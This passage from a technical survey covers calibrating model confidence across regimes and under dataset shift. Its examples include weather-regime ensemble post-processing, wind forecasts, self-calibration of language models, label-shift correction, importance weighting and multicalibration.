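The detector's probabilities need calibrating as well. If it gave A a probability of 0.95 when the true figure was 0.80, the mixture would return 0.935 instead of 0.89. A simple alternative is to group the calibration cases by predicted regime instead of true regime, and fit a map to each group. With enough data, this gives 0.89 and 0.71 without needing regime probabilities, as long as the detector is as accurate in use as it was on the calibration cases. Mixing is more flexible when the detector's confidence varies between cases.

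### Weather regimes and ensemble forecasts

Weather forecasting has the most developed methods for this problem. An ensemble forecast is a set of runs of a numerical weather model from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the runs, or members, indicates how uncertain the forecast is, but it is typically too narrow. Forecasters therefore fit a statistical correction to past forecasts and observations. For wind speed, one such correction is

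$$y\mid x\sim N_0(\alpha+\beta\bar x,\ \gamma+\delta s^2),$$

where $\bar x$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the members, and $N_0$ is a normal distribution cut off at zero. The four parameters correct both the centre and the spread. This is a pooled map for a whole distribution instead of a single probability.

Allen, Ferro and Kwasniok (2019), in *Regime-dependent statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, introduced a version that depends on the state of the atmosphere, and tested it on a highly idealised simulation. A year later, Allen, Ferro and Kwasniok (2020), in *Recalibrating wind-speed forecasts using regime-dependent ensemble model output statistics*, tried it in more realistic settings. Each regime has its own four parameters, and the forecast is the mixture

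$$y\mid x\sim\sum_r w_r\,N_0(\alpha_r+\beta_r\bar x,\ \gamma_r+\delta_r s^2).$$

Clustering maps of upper-air pressure over Europe and the North Atlantic gave four winter regimes. Two are the positive and negative phases of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a seesaw in pressure between Iceland and the Azores. The others are the Atlantic ridge, with high pressure over the eastern North Atlantic, and European blocking, with high pressure over Scandinavia. Each spell of a regime lasted four to six days on average.

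The weights $w_r$ should be the probabilities of the regimes at the time the forecast is for. Allen and colleagues considered three sources:

- Today's regime: the current regime gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.
- Transition frequencies: the weights are the frequencies with which each regime followed today's in the past. Blocking was still present after two days with probability 0.657, the positive NAO with probability 0.740 and the Atlantic ridge with probability 0.565.
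- Ensemble shares: if seven of ten members predict blocking, its weight is 0.7.

If the same transition frequencies held for the next two days, blocking would have a probability of only 0.47 after four days. Blocking occurs on 24% of winter days overall, so today's regime soon loses its predictive value. Within a few days, weights based only on today's regime became worse forecasts of the regime than the long-run frequencies. Transition frequencies stayed slightly better than these, and ensemble shares were the best of the three at every lead time up to a week.

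The method sets the weights first, then fits each regime's parameters, counting each past day according to its weight for that regime. If the weight is simply the regime on the day the forecast is issued, the blocking parameters are fitted to all forecasts issued during blocking, whatever weather followed. This is the same as fitting each regime's calibration map to the cases a detector assigns to that regime. As the lead time grows, the four corrections become alike, so the method turns into the pooled correction rather than making the forecasts worse.

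### Skill by lead time

Allen and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which is the Brier score for the event "the wind speed is at most $u$", integrated over every speed $u$. They also computed forecasts using the regime that actually occurred. Forecasters can't know this in advance, but these forecasts give a rough upper bound on the benefit.

The first test used a simplified simulation of the Northern Hemisphere, with 15 years of daily forecasts for fitting and 15 for testing. At a site in the western Atlantic where the regimes strongly affect the wind, knowing the true regime improved the score by almost 5% at long lead times. A week ahead, the improvement reached 12% in the regime with the weakest winds. Using today's regime instead made no meaningful difference, while using ensemble shares gave a small but statistically significant gain five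 and six days ahead.

The second test used archived forecasts from an American weather model for 1,353 locations in western Europe and the nearby Atlantic, with 15 winters for fitting and ten for testing. For forecasts one week ahead, both practical methods did about as well as the pooled correction, while using the true regime clearly improved forecasts around the North Sea. At a location near Bergen, Norway, using ensemble shares worked about as well as using the true regime up to four days ahead, but helped less at longer lead times. The benefit of using the true regime grew with lead time and reached 4% during the positive NAO.

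Knowing the regime helps most at long lead times, when the regime is hardest to predict. A day ahead, the ensemble is fairly accurate in every regime, so there is little to correct. A week ahead, the raw forecast contains little information, and the best available forecast is close to the typical wind speed of the coming regime. In the simulation, the correlation across locations between how strongly the regimes affect wind speed and how much knowing the true regime improves the forecast rose from 0.06 a day ahead to 0.85 a week ahead.

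A better weather model might not increase the gain. It would predict regimes more accurately, but Allen and colleagues also expect its errors to be smaller and to differ less between regimes.

*DeRegiME*, a neural forecasting model, lets the regime weights vary with the forecast horizon. For one data set, *DeRegiME* (2026) reports that the model used almost only one regime at short horizons and many at long ones.

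### Deciding where to condition

The regime-dependent method had four times as many parameters as the pooled one but did no worse, which Allen and colleagues attribute to the large training set. In a follow-up with less data, *Incorporating the North Atlantic Oscillation into the post-processing of MOGREPS-G*, Allen, Evans and colleagues corrected the UK Met Office's 18-member ensemble at 106 stations in the UK and Ireland. They fitted the parameters to data from 2018 and tested them on data from 2019, using three regimes: negative NAO, positive NAO and neither.

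One day ahead, the observed wind speed should fall within the forecast's 90% interval on 90% of days:

| Correction | Negative NAO | Positive NAO | Neither | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 92.0% | 87.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Separate for each regime | 90.3% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 90.1% |

The pooled intervals were too narrow during the positive phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, which brings strong winds, and slightly too wide otherwise. Separate corrections for each regime removed most of both errors. But for forecasts five days ahead, they improved the overall score at only about 66% of stations and made it worse at the rest.

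To predict which stations would benefit, Allen and colleagues measured how much the average wind speed varies between regimes:

$$\rho=\sum_{r=1}^{3}\frac{n_r}{n}\,(\bar y_r-\bar y)^2.$$

Here $n_r$ of the $n$ training cases fall in regime $r$, $\bar y_r$ is their average wind speed, and $\bar y$ is the average over all cases. If two equally common regimes had averages of 6 and 10 metres per second, $\rho$ would be 4. $\rho$ was highest at coastal stations. Forecasts improved more where $\rho$ was larger. They got worse where it was low, because the extra parameters added more noise than information.

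Their hybrid method uses separate corrections only where $\rho$ exceeds a chosen threshold, and the pooled correction elsewhere. This removed the harm below the threshold and kept the gains above it. No single threshold suits every application, because the noise depends on the amount of training data, so the threshold is best chosen using held-out forecasts. The improvement was fairly small when averaged over all stations and days, but at one station on the south-west coast of Wales it was almost 20% during the positive NAO for forecasts 36 hours ahead.

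The measure $\rho$ resembles the earlier formula for the maximum gain from context, but it doesn't take the forecast into account. If the ensemble already captured the full effect of the NAO at a station, $\rho$ could be large even with nothing left to correct. Computing the same variance from the errors of the pooled forecast would avoid this problem, but it would miss regimes that differ only in the size of their errors.

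Other methods draw on broader data when too few past errors match the current regime. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) adjusts forecasts of electricity demand every hour, using errors from the last 14 days in the current workload regime. If there are fewer than 200 of these, it uses the errors from all regimes. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) weights each past error by how similar the regime probabilities at the time were to the current ones. With two regimes, A and B, if A now has a probability of 0.8, an error from when A had a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, and an error from when A had a probability of 0.1 gets 0.26. When a few errors carry too much of the total weight, the method falls back on broader weights.

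### Time since the last change

A forecaster may know the current regime but not when it will end. Ezzat, Jun and Ding (2019), in *Spatio-Temporal Short-Term Wind Forecast*, studied this problem with a year of hourly data from 200 turbines on an American wind farm, where wind speed or direction changed markedly every ten hours on average. They defined six regimes by combining three ranges of wind speed with two of direction. Their basic forecast uses only data since the last regime change, so it assumes that the current regime will continue.

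They correct this forecast by an amount that depends on the current regime and on $x$, the number of hours from the last regime change to the hour of the forecast:

$$c(x)=\psi_1\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln x-\psi_2}{\psi_3}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the correction moves from zero towards $\psi_1$ as the spell gets longer. Each regime has its own three parameters, which determine whether the shift is sudden or gradual. The correction is upward in light winds, because stronger winds tend to follow them.

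The main rival was a Markov-switching model, which makes a forecast for each regime and averages them using transition probabilities. These are the average errors in wind speed, in metres per second:

| Hours ahead | Basic forecast | With correction | Markov-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 1.89 | 2.09 |
| 8 | 2.51 | 2.29 | 2.45 |
| 12 | 2.87 | 2.56 | 2.61 |

At short horizons, much of Ezzat and colleagues' advantage comes from a better basic forecast, although they attribute the advantage mainly to their use of the time since the last regime change. They apply no correction one hour ahead, and four hours ahead the basic forecast accounts for 0.13 of the 0.20 lead. The correction matters more at longer horizons. At eight hours, the basic forecast is worse than the Markov-switching one, but the corrected forecast is better. The correction shifts the centre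 of the forecast distribution without changing its spread, so it cannot fix intervals that are too narrow.

### Detecting a change in a stream of questions

When nobody has defined the regimes, a system can watch for signs of a change and recalibrate when it finds one. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, do this for language models with a method called SECL, which needs no correct answers. It monitors the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With $H_s$ as the smoothed entropy at question $s$ and $\bar H_t$ as its running average, the detector computes

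$$m_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}(H_s-\bar H_t-0.05)$$

and raises an alarm when $m_t$ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than 3. If entropy rises to 0.15 above its average, each question adds about 0.10, so the alarm comes after roughly 30 questions. In this form the test responds only to rises in entropy, and a change in accuracy that leaves entropy alone goes unnoticed.

An alarm starts a burst of recalibration over the next 50 questions:

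1. The model answers the question and states its confidence.
2. The original, unadapted model estimates the probability that this answer is true, and does the same for several alternative answers. Comparing the estimates gives a self-check score, which offsets the model's tendency to endorse any answer it sees.
3. If the two scores differ by more than one of ten confidence bins, training moves the stated confidence part of the way towards the self-check, by at most 0.075. For a stated confidence of 0.90 and a self-check of 0.30, the target is 0.825.

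SECL trains only a small set of added weights, about 0.01% to 0.02% of the model's size. The changes accumulate, so SECL keeps adjusting one map instead of storing a separate one for each regime.

Hedna and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions: 500 each of school mathematics, general exam questions, school science and common misconceptions, in that order. They then reversed the order. The table gives the ECEs:

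| Model | Stated confidence | Self-check | SECL | SECL, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.173 |

SECL reduced ECE by 56% to 78% in the original order and by 16% to 60% in the reversed order. In the original order, it also had a lower ECE than the self-check it learns from, while using less compute.

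SECL's Brier scores are less impressive, at 0.241, 0.222, 0.254 and 0.251 for the four models, in the order of the table. Using each model's overall accuracy as its confidence on every question would give 0.244, 0.229, 0.250 and 0.223, which is slightly worse than SECL on the first two models and better on the other two. The self-check had a better Brier score than SECL on three of the four models. SECL therefore brought average confidence close to accuracy but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

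A single temperature fitted to correct answers gave a lower ECE than SECL on all four models, between 0.047 and 0.080. It squeezed Llama 3.2-3B's scores into the range 0.44 to 0.56. Hedna and colleagues object to this, but a narrow range was appropriate because that model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right. The temperature did have the advantage of labelled examples from all four data sets, whereas SECL is meant for situations without labels.

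The detector mainly saves computing time. On Llama 3.2-3B, training on every question gave an ECE of 0.047, compared with 0.050 when training on only the 26% that the detector selected. Its alarms did not closely match the changes of data set. In the reversed order, SECL trained Llama 3.1-8B on 63% of the questions, which required at least 25 bursts, although the data set changed only three times. Comparing these bursts with the same number at random times would show whether their timing matters.

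Adapting to one regime can also worsen calibration in the next. In the original order, ECE on the science questions rose for all four models, including from 0.108 to 0.198 for Llama 3.1-8B. In the reversed order, it fell for the three smaller models but rose to 0.234 for Llama 3.1-8B. On a stream of 4,000 questions, SECL raised Phi's overall ECE from 0.192 to 0.259.

The method also depends on the self-check being better calibrated than the stated confidence. SECL brought no improvement for a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, whose self-check was not better calibrated. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-check with the level of agreement among ten sampled answers, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose to 0.432, because the model often repeats the same wrong answer.

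## Which dataset shifts a conditional map can survive

These maps are fitted to past cases and applied to future ones, so how long they stay accurate depends on what changes in between. A conditional map can stay accurate however much the frequencies of the contexts change. It may become inaccurate if the relation between score and outcome changes within a context, or if a case comes from a context absent from the calibration data.

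### When only the mix of contexts changes

Write $P_{\text{cal}}$ for probabilities in the calibration data and $P_{\text{use}}$ for those in the data met in use. The argument needs two assumptions:

- The event is equally frequent in both at every score and context, so $P_{\text{use}}(Y=1\mid S,C)=P_{\text{cal}}(Y=1\mid S,C)$.
- Every combination of score and context met in use also occurred in calibration.

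With enough data, a conditional map returns $P_{\text{cal}}(Y=1\mid S,C)$, which by the first assumption is also the correct probability when the model is in use. This probability does not depend on how common each context is, so the mix of contexts can change without making the map wrong. Among cases with a corrected score of 0.70, the event happens 70% of the time in each context and therefore in any mixture of them. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, make the same point about models that are calibrated in several domains at once.

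A pooled map returns an average over contexts:

$$P_{\text{cal}}(Y=1\mid S=s)=\sum_c P(Y=1\mid S=s,C=c)\,P_{\text{cal}}(C=c\mid S=s).$$

The last factor is the share of each context among cases with score $s$. If these shares change, the correct confidence for $s$ usually changes too, but the map's output stays the same.

In the two-regime example, suppose the mix moves from 50% A and 50% B to 20% A and 80% B. Accuracy at a confidence of 0.80 falls to

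$$0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.65=0.71.$$

The pooled map still returns 0.80. The conditional map returns 0.95 in A and 0.65 in B, both of which are still exact. The pooled map's errors in the two regimes no longer cancel.

A pooled map can stay calibrated when the inputs change if its errors happen to keep cancelling. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the condition for this under covariate shift, where $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed. The outcome frequency at a given score stays the same if and only if the inputs with that score have the same average true probability before and after the shift. In their example, the inputs $x$ and $-x$ share a score and a true probability, so moving the centre of the inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 changes which of the two is more common but does not affect calibration.

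### What breaks the argument

The relation between score and outcome can change within a context. If accuracy in regime B drops from 0.65 to 0.50, the conditional map is 0.15 too high there, but the pooled map is 0.30 too high, so conditioning still helps. If A and B swapped accuracies instead, the conditional map would be wrong by 0.30 in both regimes and the pooled map by only 0.15. A conditional map relies more on the old differences between contexts, so its error grows more when they reverse.

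Accuracy within a context can change even when accuracy on each kind of question stays the same. Suppose B contains two equally common kinds of question, with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.55. If the harder kind grows to 80% of B, accuracy in B falls from 0.65 to 0.59. This is covariate shift, and it miscalibrates the conditional map for the same reason that a change in the mix of A and B miscalibrates the pooled one. A finer context variable that separates the two kinds would solve the problem but require more data.

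The calibration data contain no outcomes from a new context, so separate maps have no adjustment for it, partial pooling falls back on the pooled map, and a smooth map extrapolates. The error from falling back on the pooled map depends on how unusual the new context is. If a new hospital resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones, the spread $\tau$ used in partial pooling estimates the typical error, for example 0.05. If the hospital opened because it treats a different kind of patient, $\tau$ is a poor guide to the error. The same problem can occur in a familiar context when scores fall outside their previous range, for instance when a hospital that never had scores above 0.70 starts to get scores of 0.95.

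Finally, the context variable may be a proxy. Suppose the hospital matters only because one hospital gets 80% of its cases from A and another gets 80% from B. A map conditioned on the hospital returns 0.89 and 0.71. If a reorganisation then gives both hospitals an equal mix of A and B, accuracy is 0.80 at both. The pooled map is right in this case, but the conditional map is off by 0.09 at each hospital.

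A map that relies on an imperfect regime detector can become miscalibrated when the mix of regimes changes, even if the detector works as well as before. With the earlier detector, which is 80% accurate, the map returns 0.89 when the guess is A and 0.71 when it is B. After the mix changes to 20% A and 80% B, half of the cases guessed as A are actually B. The model's accuracy is then 0.80 on cases guessed as A and 0.67 on cases guessed as B. The average corrected score is 0.77, while the true accuracy is 0.71, so conditioning on the guess removes only about a third of the pooled map's overall error.

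Unlabelled data can show that a new context has appeared or that the mix of contexts has changed. Detecting a change in how often the outcome occurs at a given score and context generally requires new outcome data, because the inputs and scores may look exactly as before.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

When a disease becomes more common, a given score should mean a higher risk, even within one hospital. The first assumption then fails, but a simple correction exists if each class still looks the same (label shift). By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the event given an input are

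$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid Y=1)}{p(x\mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. If only the base rate changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the first factor on the right stays the same. The corrected score $q$ therefore differs from the old score $s$ by a constant on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+\ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

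If the base rate rises from 0.20 to 0.35, all odds increase by a factor of 2.15, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.68 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.10. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. The paper's motivating case is a study that deliberately recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If only 2% of real patients have the disease, a score of 0.90 from such a study should be lowered to 0.16.

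The correction assumes that the original scores were calibrated and that the distribution of features within each class has not changed. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider the second assumption plausible for many diagnoses, where an underlying condition causes the features that a model uses. It is less plausible if the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes cancer, or if a new screening programme finds the disease at an earlier stage.

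Whether to apply the log-odds correction depends on why the base rate changed. In the two-regime example, the share of correct answers fell from 0.80 to 0.71 only because B became more common, which the conditional map already accounts for. Applying the correction on top would lower the map's scores from 0.95 to 0.92 in A and from 0.65 to 0.53 in B, even though the original scores were still correct. Within each context, the correction should use that context's own old and new base rates. It can also fix the regime detector's probabilities. When the share of A falls from 50% to 20%, it changes a probability of 0.80 for A to 0.50, as the example above requires.

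If nobody knows the new base rate, unlabelled cases can provide an estimate. Suppose a test is positive in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people. At a base rate of 0.20, a positive result gives a score of 0.50 and a negative one gives 0.06. In a new population, 41% of the tests are positive. The method of Saerens and colleagues starts from the old base rate and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every score for the current estimate of the base rate.
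2. Take the average corrected score as the new estimate.

The estimates rise from 0.20 to 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30, and converge to the true value of 0.35. An older method solves $0.8\pi'+0.2(1-\pi')=0.41$ directly for the base rate $\pi'$.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a neural network trained on equally sized classes. When the true base rate was 10%, the repeated correction estimated 14.7% and the direct method 18.1%. Both estimates were too close to the training base rate of 50%, as they were when the true base rate was 90%. At the 10% base rate, the repeated correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate.

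Errors in calibration can bias these estimates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states that the repeated correction is guaranteed to find the true frequencies only if the classifier is fully calibrated. Temperature scaling prepares a classifier poorly for this correction. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that average class predictions after temperature scaling differed systematically from the true class frequencies, even on data from the same distribution as the calibration set. Maps with an offset for each class can remove this bias. In an example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), recalibrating with estimated frequencies gave almost the same results as recalibrating with the true ones.

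### Reweighting the calibration data

For covariate shift, a common alternative is to make the calibration data resemble the target, the population in which the model will be used. Importance weighting gives each calibration case the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

and fits an ordinary map to the weighted cases. In the two-regime example, cases from A get a weight of $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and cases from B get $0.8/0.5=1.6$. With 1,000 calibration cases from each regime, the weighted accuracy is 0.71, so the pooled map is now right on average. It is still 0.24 too low in A and 0.06 too high in B, and the next change in the mix will require new weights. Reweighting is therefore most useful when the context of individual cases is unavailable at prediction time.

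Large weights reduce the effective sample size, so $n$ weighted cases are equivalent to roughly $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$ unweighted ones. The 2,000 cases above are equivalent to about 1,470. If only 20 of them came from B but B made up half of the target, each case from B would have a weight of 50, and all 2,000 would be equivalent to about 79. The loss grows quickly with the number of features. If the target differs by half a standard deviation in each of 20 independent, normally distributed features, 2,000 cases are equivalent to about 13.

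The weights also have to be estimated from unlabelled data, which is difficult with many features, as Joo and Klabjan (2024) note in *IW-GAE*. Their method groups cases by confidence and estimates each group's accuracy on the labelled data twice, once directly and once through the weights. It then chooses weights that make the two estimates agree, instead of trying to get each weight right. Joo and Klabjan report that this improved calibration by 22% on average over the best earlier methods. No choice of weights can help where the target contains inputs that the calibration data lack, because there are no cases to reweight.

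Dong and colleagues avoid weights by changing the model's scores during training. An extra output layer, trained on the labelled data, estimates the true probability for each input. Their expectation consistency loss then compares the averages of these estimates in each confidence bin $j$:

$$L=\sum_j\frac{n_j^{\text{use}}}{n^{\text{use}}}\,\bigl|\bar p_j^{\,\text{cal}}-\bar p_j^{\,\text{use}}\bigr|.$$

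Here $\bar p_j$ is the average estimate in bin $j$, and $n_j^{\text{use}}$ of the $n^{\text{use}}$ unlabelled target cases fall in that bin. If all the cases in A and B are scored 0.80, the averages are 0.80 and 0.71 and the loss is 0.09. The loss drops to zero if the model gives A and B different scores. The method therefore adds information about the context to the score, so a pooled map is then enough.

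The method's weak point is the extra layer, whose estimates must hold for target inputs unlike any labelled ones. Dong and colleagues prove that estimating the loss takes about as much data as estimating ECE, but their bound has no term for errors in that layer. In their hardest test, a small network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers in street photographs. The method cut the network's ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%, while a method based on importance weighting gave 63.7% and one designed for worst-case shifts gave 23.7%. Calibration with labelled target data reached 1.0%, so avoiding extreme weights helped a great deal in this test but did not replace target labels.

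### Estimates for populations not yet seen

Both reweighting and the consistency loss need inputs from the target before they can begin. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, ask whether one predictor can work for many future populations without this. They assume that $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed, and they replace groups with a collection $\mathcal C$ of weighting functions. The predictor $p$ must satisfy

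$$\bigl|E_{\text{cal}}[c(X)\,(Y-p(X))]\bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal C.$$

If the collection contains the weights $w$ that turn the calibration population into the target, then

$$E_{\text{cal}}[w(X)\,(Y-p(X))]=E_{\text{use}}[Y-p(X)],$$

so the average prediction in the target is within $\alpha$ of the true average outcome. Nobody needs to know which weights in the collection will turn out to be the right ones. For example, any mix of A and B corresponds to weights that are constant within each regime, so a predictor that is accurate on average in A and in B is accurate on average in every mix. If the collection contains only an approximation to the right weights, the guarantee loosens by the size of the misfit.

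Kim and colleagues call this condition multicalibration, but explain in a footnote that it is the weaker variant, multiaccuracy. The result above therefore concerns the average outcome in the target, not calibration at each score. For calibration in the target, the condition must hold separately at each score:

$$E_{\text{cal}}[w(X)\,(Y-s)\mid p(X)=s]=0.$$

In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) explain that a predictor meeting this condition stays calibrated after the shift. For the predictor to stay multicalibrated as well, the collection must also contain the product of $w$ with each of its other functions. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends both kinds of guarantee to a broader family of prediction errors.

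In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues used one American health survey to estimate 15-year mortality in another. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, which had fewer old people. A random forest trained on the first survey missed the second survey's average mortality by 1.1 percentage points, and a multiaccurate version missed it by 0.5. The multiaccurate version had a smaller error than the original forest in 11 of 12 demographic groups. In seven of the 12, it beat importance weights fitted separately to each group, even though it was fitted without the second survey.

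A second experiment, on voter turnout, shows that accuracy under a shift depends heavily on the collection. Kim and colleagues created increasingly extreme shifts by exaggerating the differences between two sets of interviews. Importance weighting was right on average but varied widely between samples, and limiting the largest weights reduced the variation but introduced errors. A predictor corrected with decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the shift, and badly when a logistic formula had. A larger collection covers more shifts but requires more data, and without data from the target nobody can confirm that the collection is large enough.

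### Calibration across domains and spurious features

Even if the relation between inputs and outcomes differs between domains, a model's calibration in several of them can indicate how it will behave in a new one. Wald and colleagues consider a model that gives some patients a 0.90 probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may rely on a spurious feature, one whose relation to the illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

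Suppose two yes-or-no features predict an illness that half of the patients have. A symptom matches the diagnosis in 75% of cases everywhere. A mark on the X-ray matches it in 90% of cases at one hospital and 80% at another. A model based on the mark has a pooled confidence of 0.85, which is too low at the first hospital and too high at the second. A model based on the symptom has a confidence of 0.75 and is calibrated at both. If the mark matches the diagnosis in only 10% of cases at a third hospital, the model based on it is right 10% of the time there with a confidence of 0.85, while the symptom model stays calibrated.

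Separate maps for the two hospitals would correct the first model's confidence to 0.90 and 0.80. The model would then look well calibrated at both but still fail just as badly at the third. Wald and colleagues therefore ask whether a single score, without the hospital as an input, is calibrated in every domain. It makes sense to check how much calibration differs between domains before fitting a conditional map, because the map will hide the differences.

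Wald and colleagues prove for a simple setting that calibration in enough domains rules out spurious features. The assumptions are strict:

- The class determines the features, which follow a normal distribution within each class.
- The class frequencies and the behaviour of the stable features are the same in every domain.
- The classifier is linear and exactly calibrated in each training domain.
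- There are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, and the domains differ in sufficiently varied ways.

The classifier must then give every spurious feature a weight of zero, and it stays calibrated in any new domain of the same kind. With ten spurious features, this result requires at least 21 domains. A similar theorem for regression allows some features to cause the outcome. Both theorems assume unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues regard them as motivation for using the method in practice, not as a full justification. Calibration alone is not enough, since a classifier that always predicts the base rate would also be calibrated.

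They propose three methods based on this idea: choosing among accurate models by their average ECE over the training domains, fitting an isotonic regression that minimises the largest squared error in any domain, and penalising calibration errors in each domain during training. On satellite images, the training penalty raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%, but that gain is less certain because the original model's accuracy varied by 14 points between runs. Isotonic regression reached 71.2% accuracy on the tissue images, whether it was fitted to all the hospitals together or to minimise the largest error.

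Wu and colleagues connect this approach with multicalibration by letting the weighting functions depend on the outcome as well as the input. These functions can describe a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, which ordinary groups cannot. If a predictor is multicalibrated for the weights that lead to each target, recalibrating its scores cannot noticeably improve it on any target. However, a useful predictor of this kind may not exist. The true probabilities satisfy every ordinary multicalibration condition but may not satisfy these, and if the outcome itself is one of the weights, only a predictor that is never wrong satisfies them.

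## Experiments on conditional calibration under dataset shift

A conditional map is sure to withstand only a change in the mix of contexts, and real shifts seldom stop there. Experiments therefore have to measure how much of a correction survives. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They showed how a pooled map behaves under shift but did not test conditional maps.

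"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) fitted a single temperature to ordinary validation data and then made the test data steadily less familiar. It applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to photographs at five strengths. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, it replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values. It also rotated handwritten digits and tested a text classifier on newsgroups it had not been trained on. It compared temperature scaling with other methods, including ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starts.

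These are the quartiles of ECE over all the shifted versions of each data set:

| Data | Scores | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uncorrected | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | One temperature | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Uncorrected | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | One temperature | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
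| ImageNet | Ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Ad clicks | Uncorrected | 4.1% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Ad clicks | One temperature | 5.5% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Ad clicks | Ensemble | 4.4% | 10.0% | 14.1% |

On photographs in this study, the temperature fitted before the shift still reduced calibration error under heavy distortion, but the error grew faster than the correction. People often cite the study as proof that temperature scaling fails under shift, which is too strong a claim for photographs.

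On ad clicks, temperature scaling raised the median log loss from 0.788 to 0.829. Always predicting 50% would have given 0.693, so lowering the model's confidence would have helped. Since scaling increased the loss instead, the fitted temperature was almost certainly below 1, which makes a model more confident. The model had probably been underconfident on ordinary data, and correcting for that made its predictions worse once the features became unreliable.

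### A benchmark on real shifts

Results on artificially distorted images do not always carry over to the shifts that users meet. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts. Depending on the task, the test images came from mammography scanners absent from the training data, from hospitals that stain tissue differently, from wildlife cameras in new places, or from sketches and clip art instead of photographs. The researchers combined five training losses with ten methods for correcting the confidence scores after training.

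The best calibration maps were fitted on sets that also contained images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. No class is correct for a texture, so its label gives every class the same probability. The map is then fitted as usual.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a two-class model scores every case 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, so its best temperature is 1. If it also scores the textures 0.90, the average target becomes

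$$\frac{0.90+0.1\times0.50}{1.1}=0.864,$$

and the fitted temperature rises to 1.19. Every case loses about 4 points of confidence. This is still a pooled map, only a more cautious one. It helps if accuracy drops and hurts if it doesn't, and on five of the eight tasks Roschewitz and colleagues saw lower error under shift come at the expense of calibration on the original kind of data.

When the maps could use the textures, statistical tests found no significant difference between them. Energy-based scaling, which computes a temperature for each case from its logits, had led earlier tests on artificial distortions. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good, so most of the advantage of energy-based scaling probably came from the unrelated images it had always used, and little from adjusting each case separately.

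Density-aware calibration, which adjusts each case's temperature by how far the case is from the training data, much as the atypicality-aware map does, also had mixed results. It helped substantially on mammograms, raised the error on tissue images when combined with two of the maps, and made little difference on three other tasks. The benchmark did not include the atypicality-aware map.

Averaging three networks improved calibration under shift whichever correction was used, but adding textures to the calibration set often made ensembles worse, reversing the main finding. This is probably because averaging networks that disagree already lowers confidence, and the added textures then lower it too far. The best results overall came from fine-tuning large pretrained networks, correcting each with an ordinary temperature, and then averaging them. Conditional maps therefore have to improve on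 a strong baseline that needs no context variable.

### Pooled maps fitted to perturbed images

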